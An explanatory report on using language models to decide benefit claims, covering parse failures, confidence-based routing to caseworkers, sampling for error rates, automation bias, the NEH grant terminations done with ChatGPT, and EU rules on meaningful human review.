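Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims and its parser cannot read 3% of the model's replies. Those 300 claims go to caseworkers. The program decides the other 9,700 and gets 5% of them wrong, leaving 485 unreviewed errors. If the agency then enforces the output format so that every reply parses, the program decides those 300 claims as well.

| Pipeline | Claims reviewed | Unreviewed errors |
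|---|---|---|
| Free text, with unreadable replies sent to people | 300 | 485 |
| Enforcement, 5% of the 300 decided wrongly | 0 | 500 |
| Enforcement, 40% of the 300 decided wrongly | 0 | 605 |

The figures are invented. They assume that caseworkers decide the 300 claims correctly and that enforcement leaves the other 9,700 decisions unchanged.

If the program gets 5% of the 300 claims with previously unreadable replies wrong, those claims are no harder than the rest, and the agency can get back to 485 errors by checking any 300 claims at random. If it gets 40% of them wrong, checking 300 random claims finds only about 18 of the 605 errors and leaves 587. Caseworkers would have found 120 errors by checking the 300 claims with unreadable replies instead, because parsing happened to fail on harder claims.

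### Whether unreadable replies come from hard claims

Parse failures become more common on harder tasks. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Llama-3 8B's failure rate rose from 0.1% on one set of science questions to 25.2% on a much harder set. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), which tested spatial reasoning on grids, 10% of GPT-4o's responses were unusable because they were unreadable or incomplete, and the share grew with grid size. Harder questions also tend to get longer replies, which offer more chances for formatting errors and are more likely to reach the token limit.

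The agency needs to know how many of the unreadable replies are wrong, and this varies widely between models. In the Gisserot-Boukhlef study, about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's replies to maths problems were unreadable, but only 2.6 percentage points of that 20% contained right answers, so nearly nine in ten of the unreadable replies were wrong. Llama-3 70B gave many unreadable replies to competition problems, but only about 22% of them were wrong. An unreadable reply would therefore have been a good reason to involve a person with Qwen, but with Llama the problem was mostly format. The wrong replies include those that stopped before reaching an answer, and the model might have got some of those right under enforcement.

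The content of unreadable replies also matters. Srivastava and colleagues found that 47% of the replies their parser could not read contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% repeated themselves endlessly. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unreadable answers were refusals to call a person "good" or "bad" on so little information. An enum without an escape value would have blocked these refusals.

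Other results suggest little or no link between parse failures and difficulty. Neveditsin and colleagues found that longer clinical notes produced more unreadable outputs, but the correlation was only 0.08, so length explained less than 1% of the variation. *Pramana* (2026), which trained a model to reason in a fixed sequence of steps, found no link between parse failures and difficulty, but it had only ten problems and six failures, too few to detect anything but a very strong link. Some of those failures occurred because the model left out the section for stating that the evidence is insufficient.

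A model's formatting habits can matter more than difficulty or length. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence a model's judgements, failed to parse 7.09% of 84,088 yes-or-no answers. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the models, the rate depended on the content of the earlier messages, but for Opus it hardly did.

An agency that has been sending unreadable replies to caseworkers can answer this question for itself by running those 300 claims through the enforced pipeline and comparing the results with the caseworkers' decisions. If 40% disagree, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from 5%.

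### Checking a random sample

A random sample can show how often the enforced pipeline is wrong, just as it can show how often a parser misreads replies. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n checked decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 3,000 checked decisions, the limit is about 0.1%. A pipeline that gets 5% of claims wrong will never produce such a sample, and its operators need an estimate instead. The number of checks for a margin of error d is

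n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

which is 1,825 for a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The size of the caseload has little effect on these numbers. For 10,000 claims, a correction for the small total brings 1,825 down to about 1,540, or 15% of all claims. For a million claims, the agency still needs about 1,820, or less than 0.2%.

The margin of error is wider for rare types of claim. If a tenth of the 1,825 checked claims involve several jobs, an error rate of 40% among them has a margin of 7 points. The agency could sample extra claims from this group, sample approvals and denials separately, and then weight the results by each group's share of all claims.

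The checks also have to be more reliable than the pipeline they measure. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with data that staff had entered during routine work at a radiation oncology service. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine test data did not match the reviewed values. An agency that compared its pipeline with old decisions of that quality could mistake many right answers for errors, so someone should review the cases where the two disagree.

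Reviewing a random sample of claims gives a good estimate of the error rate but corrects few of the errors. Checking 1,825 of 10,000 claims finds only about 18% of the errors, because about 18% of the claims are checked.

### Sending the least confident decisions to people

Reviewers find more errors per hour if they check the decisions most likely to be wrong. Usually, the program acts on decisions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a caseworker. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces this idea to research on selective classification, which studies how many cases a system must leave undecided to reach a given accuracy on the rest.

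The method depends on how well the confidence score separates right decisions from wrong ones. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares several confidence scores on five sets of texts, such as customers' banking questions and factual claims. The table gives averages over nine models. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of answers that are right.

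| Source of the confidence score | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Percentage that the model states after answering | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Phrase such as "very confident" after answering | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities of the allowed labels | 0.76 | 0.22 |

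Probabilities of the allowed labels are best at separating correct decisions from wrong ones, but they are poorly calibrated, so a 90% threshold does not mean that one automated decision in ten is wrong. The agency can correct the calibration using a small set of checked claims, without changing the order of the scores. Verbal expressions of confidence are the best calibrated but would be a poor way to choose claims for review.

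Across Cook and Song's real label sets, the two ways of computing the probabilities had the same average accuracy, 72.3%, and almost the same separation, although blocking token by token gave "approve" 40% instead of 86% in the earlier "defer" example.

Even a separation of 0.76 leaves people with a lot to review. The next table shows what it would mean for 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong, assuming the scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width.

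| Claims reviewed, least confident first | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate among automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 | 320 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 270 | 230 | 2.9% |
| 5,000 | 415 | 85 | 1.7% |
| 7,500 | 475 | 25 | 1.0% |

Reviewers find 180 errors in the first 1,000 decisions they check, compared with 50 in a random selection of the same size. But they must check 7,500 decisions to reduce the error rate among the automated decisions from 5% to 1%, because many errors have high confidence scores.

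Better scores for deciding which records to review first can reduce this workload. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) simulated reviews of 136 cancer patients' records, in which a model had worked out the sequence of treatments. To leave errors in only 5% of all the records, a clinician would have to review 81.9% of them in random order, 62.2% if they were ordered by the model's own confidence, and 44.6% if they were ordered by the study's new score. The result for random order implies that the model had made an error in more than a quarter of the records, so a better model would also have saved a lot of reviewing.

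Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, is more pessimistic about standard scores. When a model extracted fields from business documents, filtering them by token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated sampling accepted nearly everything at practical thresholds. Kumar proposes comparing two readings of the document that tend to make different errors. One tends to invent values for missing fields, and the other to overlook fields that don't stand out on the page. The fields that scored highest under this method were 99.1% accurate, 25.8 points above the average. Kumar works for a financial software vendor, and an agency would also need to know what share of its fields reached that top group.

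Letting the model reason first helps accuracy but can make the confidence score less reliable. In the algebra example from Reddy and colleagues, the model gave its wrong answer, 27, a probability of 0.46 under enforcement, low enough for most thresholds to catch. After writing a draft, it gave the right answer a probability close to 1. But a draft with a wrong conclusion would probably lead to an equally high score, since the model only has to copy the conclusion. In the claim with the misread payslip, the `reason` field already states that the income is over the limit, which makes "deny" almost certain. Any doubt would appear in the digits of `monthly_income`, so the program should record the probabilities there as well. Cook and Song's models answered without reasoning first, so their figures may not hold for a pipeline that uses reasoning.

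### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. Unlike a threshold chosen by eye, this guarantees how often the right answer will be among the answers kept.

Suppose caseworkers have checked 999 claims. For each one, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the right decision. It sorts these probabilities from high to low and, for a guarantee of 95%, takes the 950th, say 30%. For a new claim, the program keeps every decision with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives "approve" 75% and "deny" 25%, only "approve" remains and the program pays the claim. If it gives them 65% and 35%, both remain and the claim goes to a caseworker.

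If the new claims come from the same population as the 999, the decisions kept will include the right one at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but people will then have to review more claims.

But more than 5% of the automated decisions can be wrong. When both decisions remain, the right one is always among them, so all the misses fall on the automated decisions. If both remain for 40% of claims and the misses make up 5% of all claims, 8.3% of the automated decisions are wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* cites a variant that instead uses the checked cases to reach a chosen accuracy on the decisions the system keeps, which is closer to what the agency wants.

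The guarantee covers the 300 claims that enforcement has just automated only if the checked claims include those that the old parser could not read. The method also works only if the allowed answers include a correct one, so no threshold can make up for a missing escape value.

### What rescaling hides

Confidence scores under enforcement are usually the rescaled probabilities of the allowed answers. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.06 and "deny" 0.02, and the decoder blocks the other 92%. After rescaling, "approve" has 0.06/0.08, or 75%, and "deny" has 25%. A very different claim can end up with the same values:

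| Claim | "approve" | "deny" | Masked mass | "approve" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip missing | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 75% |
| Income close to the limit | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 75% |

The model's output favours approval by three to one in the second claim. Without the restriction, its answer to the first would probably have been a request for the payslip. A program that receives only the rescaled values can't distinguish the two cases. If the model had assigned "deny" a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02 in the first claim, "approve" would have reached 97% after rescaling, enough to pass almost any threshold.

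*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) rescaled token probabilities in this way and found that they tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated in words. The stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

### Masked mass as a trigger for review

Masked mass, the probability the model gives to blocked tokens, would flag the claim with the missing payslip, but it would also flag claims where the blocked tokens were only another way to phrase the same answer.

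Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated the calibration error of five small models with both raw and rescaled probabilities. The two errors differed by 0.149 on average. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B judging whether film reviews were positive, with an error of 0.891 using raw probabilities and 0.066 using rescaled ones. These figures imply that the model was right about nine times in ten but put almost all its probability on tokens other than the labels. A rule that sent every answer with a high probability on non-label tokens to a person would have sent nearly all of this model's film review answers, most of which were correct.

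*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total raw probability of the labels mostly reflected whether the model had understood the task, rather than its general uncertainty, as first hypothesized. Rescaling improved the confidence scores.

The best evidence in favour comes from Lee's tool-choice tests, where the right response was sometimes "None". Among requests on which a model had correctly abstained without the enum, Lee counted how often adding the enum made it name a tool, which is the failure an agency would want to catch. For Qwen3-4B in English, this happened in at most 11% of cases when the masked mass was below 0.15, but in 71% when it was above 0.26. However, the group above 0.26 had only 35 observations, the same model's rate in that range was just 13% in Korean, and the smallest model showed no clear pattern.

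Masked mass is even less useful with the chat format that most deployed systems use. When Lee switched to that format, the typical masked mass at the first token rose to between 0.85 and 1.00, because the models began their replies with other words, such as by repeating the cue "tool:". With a threshold of 0.5, a person would then have to review almost every case.

The numbers may look better in a `decision` field that follows other JSON fields, because the model is less likely to begin with a preamble there, but this needs testing. The agency could record both the masked mass and the rescaled confidence for claims that caseworkers have checked, and compare how many errors each one identifies.

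An escape value makes the same information easier to use. Suppose 0.80 of the 0.92 in the claim with the missing payslip belongs to "insufficient evidence", and the developer adds that value to the enum. After rescaling, "insufficient evidence" has 91% of the probability, "approve" 7% and "deny" 2%. The program can also send a claim to a caseworker when the escape value comes second with, say, 20%. An escape value helps only if the model gives it some probability, and several of the small models in *PhantomFill* may not.

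### Workloads measured in practice

*End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, a study of stroke patients, used small models to extract data from emergency records. Clinicians reviewed 289 of the records, 24.8% of the total, selected through a combination of flags and random checks. The table shows why each record was chosen.

| Reason for review | Records | With at least one error |
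|---|---|---|
| Low score on a text-similarity check | 93 | 62.4% |
| Pipeline had used its fallback method | 14 | 78.6% |
| Random choice from the unflagged records | 182 | 3.8% |

The flags covered only about 9% of all records. Applying the 3.8% to all the unflagged records suggests that about 41 of them had errors, compared with 69 of the flagged ones, so the flags caught roughly five in every eight records with errors. About 34 records with errors would have remained unreviewed, though the random sample contained only seven errors, so the true number could be anywhere from about 16 to 68. The 182 random checks were the hospital's only source of information about errors in unflagged records.

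Only 9% of the errors in the stroke study were values the model made up. Ambiguous descriptions caused 45%, and expressions of time, such as "diagnosed several years ago", caused 28%. Others came from abbreviations like "CA", which can stand for cancer or cardiac arrest. All of these errors can produce a valid value.

Low confidence was a much weaker sign of error in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026). Two experts reviewed the 40 decisions about clinical-trial protocol data in which a model was least confident, and agreed with 35. They also agreed with all 24 decisions in a random sample. The study concludes that the result is about as accurate as having two people do all the work, but finding no errors in 24 decisions is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%.

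In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, people took 2.5 minutes to read a hospital admission note, at a cost of $0.63 to $0.83, while the model took 4 to 6 seconds and cost $0.03. At 2.5 minutes each, the 1,825 random checks would take an agency 76 hours, and reviewing 7,500 claims would take more than 300 hours. A claim with several documents would probably take longer to review than one note.

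*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) proposes using a model to replace one of the two people who normally read each abstract when choosing studies for a literature review. It estimates that this would cut the work from 14 to 7 hours for one review and from 129 to 64.5 for another. The saving is exactly half because the study assumes a person spends 30 seconds on each abstract with or without the model. A person would still review every abstract.

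Checking a model's work can take more or less time than doing it from scratch. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* compared the two by having four clinicians each extract data from ten patients' records by hand and correct a model's output for ten others. The study reports gains in both speed and accuracy. Its software showed the source passage next to each value, so an agency that gave its caseworkers only the model's decision should not expect the same gains.

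Reviewers do not have to check every field either. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared how three models and people filled in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports, and found that the models and people tended to make different mistakes. It recommends automatic checks for mechanical errors and human review for fields whose meaning is easy to misjudge. In a benefits claim, code could check that the dates are possible and the sums add up, and a caseworker could judge whether an informal letter from a landlord counts as a tenancy agreement.

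### What uniform outputs make possible

The strongest argument for restricting the answers is that the agency can then choose which claims to review. In the example with 605 unreviewed errors, it could keep its 300 reviews and use them on the riskiest claims. To get back to 485 unreviewed errors, it would have to find 120 errors in those reviews. That means 40% of the chosen claims would have to be wrong, almost seven times the overall rate of about 6%. The flags in the stroke study achieved a similar ratio, since 64% of the flagged records had errors, compared with an estimated 9% overall. But if the agency's flags worked only as well as low confidence did in the trial protocols, where 5 of 40 low-confidence decisions were wrong, it would find about 38 errors in 300 reviews, and the old parse failures would have been a better trigger for review.

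Fixed values are also easy to count. With 1,000 claims a week and a usual approval rate of 70%, chance alone moves the weekly rate by less than 3 percentage points in 19 weeks out of 20. A sudden rise to 75% would give the agency reason to look for a cause, such as a new model version or a changed application form. If the pipeline parses free text instead, a change in the model's wording can alter which replies the parser can read, which may move the approval rate even if the decisions stay the same. Before installing a new model, the agency could run last month's claims through it and have caseworkers review only those whose decision changed.

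The agency could even run two models on every claim, which costs little compared with a caseworker's time, and review the claims on which they disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had put texts into categories. When two people agreed on a text, the models agreed with a third person about 89% of the time in the more reliable datasets. When the two people disagreed, this fell to 66%, and the models also disagreed with each other much more. So models do tend to disagree on the texts that people find hard. Comparing two models would not reveal a payslip that both misread in the same way, so the agency would still need its random sample to find out how often that happens.

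## Can a reviewer catch a wrong decision from a label and a short reason?

However the agency selects claims for review, a review doesn't help if the caseworker confirms a wrong decision. The caseworker may see a written assessment, a record with a one-line reason, or only the word "approve", and this partly determines whether they catch the error.

### What the short form leaves out

Suppose a payslip shows £1,260 but covers two weeks instead of a month. The household earns about £2,730 a month, so the right answer is to deny the claim. A model that answers in prose might write:

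> The payslip shows £1,260. I can't make out the pay period, so I have assumed this is a month's pay. On that basis the household qualifies, though a bank statement would confirm it.

A caseworker who reads this knows exactly what to check. With the housing-claim schema, the same model might return:

```json
{"monthly_income": 1260,
 "reason": "Income is below the limit of £1,800.",
 "decision": "approve"}
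```

This is the same record that the pipeline returned for the claimant who really earns £1,260 a month. The hedge and the assumption are both gone. Prose can also reveal that the model misunderstood the file, for example that it mistook the £1,260 for a pension or the landlord for the tenant. A reviewer can't detect such a misunderstanding from the label alone.

Hedges affect how people use an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the search engine less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

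A hedge only helps if the model hedges more when it is wrong. Cook and Song found that models' stated confidence, whether in words or percentages, is only moderately good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A caseworker reading prose would therefore see hedges on many correct decisions and none on some wrong ones.

The developer can keep some of this information in typed fields. A `pay_period` field with the values "month", "four weeks", "two weeks" and "unclear" would have exposed the problem with the payslip. Typed fields only cover assumptions the developer has thought of. A free-text `assumptions` field could cover others, but the model may leave it empty or fill it with remarks that apply to every claim.

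### How much time a label saves

A reviewer can read a label in about two seconds and a paragraph in perhaps thirty, but has to open the documents to see the payslip in either case. In the study of care-home residence, people needed 2.5 minutes for a hospital admission note. If reading the caseworker's documents takes as long, a full review takes 152 seconds with a label and 180 with a paragraph, so the label saves about 16% of the time. A caseworker who reads only the label finishes in two seconds but can't discover that the payslip covers two weeks.

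Fixed fields also keep the income in the same place on the screen and let the program group claims by denial reason, so that a caseworker can check one rule at a time. A label also contains no fluent argument that could persuade the caseworker to accept a wrong decision.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook signs of an error, or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For a caseworker, confirming the approval based on the two-week payslip would be an error of commission, and overlooking a forged tenancy agreement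 because the record contains no warning would be an error of omission.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among medical experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's advice and could revise their estimate. The system was not a language model, but the task resembles a benefits decision because the result depended on whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed this threshold to agree with the advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38.

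The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 assessments). That understates how often caseworkers would confirm a wrong decision, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. If the advice was wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 150 of them, the experts followed the wrong advice in about a quarter of those cases. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the errors larger. These results are only descriptive, because after filtering, too few assessments remained for the planned statistical tests.

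Other evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though one of the nine is listed twice. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, and all four studies that found no automation bias used experts on such tasks.

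This is encouraging for an agency with experienced caseworkers. But the survey suggests that the online workers may have done badly because they earn more by finishing tasks quickly, and an agency that sets a target for reviews per hour gives its caseworkers a similar incentive. If 95% of the labels are right, even a caseworker who approves every label will seem to be doing well.

### Advice with and without an explanation

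A reason can make a wrong answer more convincing, though it may also help a reviewer find the mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

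The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists fluent explanations as one of two ways advice from language models differs from older automated advice.

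In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims. Some read a model's explanation and others read passages from a search engine. Those who read explanations worked faster and were similarly accurate overall, but they trusted wrong explanations too much. Giving people both was no better than giving them the passages alone.

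The questions in these experiments were general and most participants had no specialist knowledge, so the results don't show how a trained caseworker would respond to a seven-word reason. But they are evidence against the assumption that replacing a label with an explanation makes review safer.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. If the reason is "Income is below the limit of £1,800", the caseworker still has to find the payslip and work out the income. "Payslip on page 3, £1,260 for 1 to 14 March" is also short, but it is faster to check because the caseworker can turn to page 3 and see the dates. The developer could ask for a page number and a copied line of text in separate fields, and ordinary code could confirm that the line appears on that page.

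### Deciding before seeing the label

The same paper reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Requiring this is one of several techniques known as cognitive forcing. In the benefits pipeline, the caseworker would read the documents, enter "approve" or "deny", and only then see the model's answer. A bare label is enough to detect a disagreement, since the program only has to compare two words. The model's reason is useful only when the answers differ.

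Deciding first does not remove the effect, because the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates before they saw the advice. The program should therefore save the caseworker's first answer and send disagreements to a second caseworker, instead of asking the first one to reconsider.

Missed errors matter most in the random sample that the agency uses to estimate its error rate. If the pipeline gets 5% of claims wrong and caseworkers who see the label miss 40% of those errors, the agency will measure an error rate of 3%. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct this underestimate.

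The agency can measure how many errors its caseworkers miss by adding claims with known wrong decisions to their queue. If they catch 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A second model used as the reviewer needs the same test. *Trusting the Tool* investigates the same over-reliance in language models that use another tool to check software for security flaws.

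### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. In the ruling *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials chose the grants.

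NEH staff first rated Biden-era grants as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, then took over. The two, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had not worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

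Fox used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that the staff had rated "N/A". For each grant, he submitted the short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

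The prompt asked for this format, but nothing enforced it. One reply, about a history of the plastics industry, is almost 180 characters long. It begins with "Yes", describes how the industry influenced city officials, and ends with "#DEI", but gives no connection between that influence and DEI.

| Grant | Reason in the spreadsheet for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
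| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It preserves the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of students preparing for health careers |
| Digitising old books with movable flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| An anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | It explores how these writers dealt with the Holocaust |

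A reader can see from the reasons alone that the Roman laws, the Dutch house and the Georgetown course have no obvious link to DEI. The reason for the flap books sounds more plausible, and only someone who reads the description will notice that the project is about displaying books so that their flaps still work. The reason for the anthology describes the project fairly, so checking its accuracy would not have saved the grant. The mistake was using the project's subject as grounds for cancellation.

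Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a list with a yes-or-no column and one headed "DEI Rationale". The list went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he emailed back that DOGE should spare grants whose stated reason made clear that they had no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name.

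When lawyers later showed McDonald individual entries, he disagreed with several, including the one for the flap books, which he said mischaracterised the grant. So someone who knows the field can find errors in one-sentence reasons. But the lawyers had picked the examples, and McDonald could take his time. In 2025, he had a list of more than a thousand grants, and Fox was pressing him for a plan by the next morning.

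McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had done "any meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a reason and kept the grant. Fox defended several of the classifications in testimony. He called a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans DEI because it focused on a single race. A more careful review by Fox might therefore have changed little.

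The label also did not always determine whether DOGE ended a grant. DOGE ended 1,057 grants because NEH staff or ChatGPT had marked them as related to DEI. It ended roughly 400 others without that mark, as part of clearing out what the Biden administration had funded, so a "No" did not protect those grants.

### What the court decided and what it did not

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because the government had punished grant holders for their perceived viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because officials had selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. DOGE also had no legal authority over the grants. The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but doesn't require it to pay out any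 money immediately.

None of these grounds concerns the form of ChatGPT's answers, and the ruling does not hold that a yes-or-no answer, a 120-character limit or the use of a language model is unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs also argued that ending grants without considering each one individually was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. This claim is the closest to the question of adequate review, but McMahon did not decide it. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

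The government attributed any classification by viewpoint to ChatGPT, but McMahon rejected this argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. If an agency lets a pipeline decide claims, a court would probably apply the same reasoning and treat the pipeline's decisions as the agency's own.

The case is weak evidence that the short format caused the errors. The question set a very low bar with the words "at all" and did not define DEI, so the model could have answered "Yes" even if it had written a page on each grant. A longer reply might have stated which meaning of DEI it used, but that would help only if someone able and willing to act on it read it. The reviewers did not open the applications, and the one official who objected could not change the outcome.

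The short reasons proved useful later, in a lawsuit. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs used records and testimony to trace DOGE's role. The government first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI tools, and released about 3,700 more after the court intervened. In hundreds of entries, the stated reason showed that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" solely because of a protected characteristic, which supported the finding on equal protection. The plaintiffs would have had a harder time showing this from the labels alone.

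### What European law asks of the reviewer

The legal duties of an agency in an EU country depend on whether a person really takes part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of housing benefit does. The GDPR allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and automated decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. A public agency would usually need such a law.

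If the agency relies on its caseworkers instead, they have to do more than click "OK". The EU data-protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) state that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. McDonald's lack of authority would have been enough to fail this standard. A screen that shows only "deny" does not meet it, even with a one-line reason added. The same screen with the payslip and the tenancy agreement could meet it if the caseworker has time to read them.

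The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, it's possible that neither the agency nor the bank would have to answer for an automated refusal.

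The case involved two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply to a model and a caseworker in one agency. If caseworkers change only two of every 1,000 recommended denials, a claimant could argue that the label is the real decision. The agency could reply that the model is accurate. The claims with known wrong decisions would help settle this, because caseworkers who check properly will overturn most of those even if they rarely overturn anything else.

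Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires designers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for benefits decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

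Article 14 does not prohibit a pipeline that returns only a label. But a caseworker can't interpret "deny" correctly without knowing which rule the model applied and which documents it had. The program can show the rule, the extracted income and the page of the payslip next to the label, without any free text from the model. The program also needs to make reversing the decision at least as easy as confirming it.
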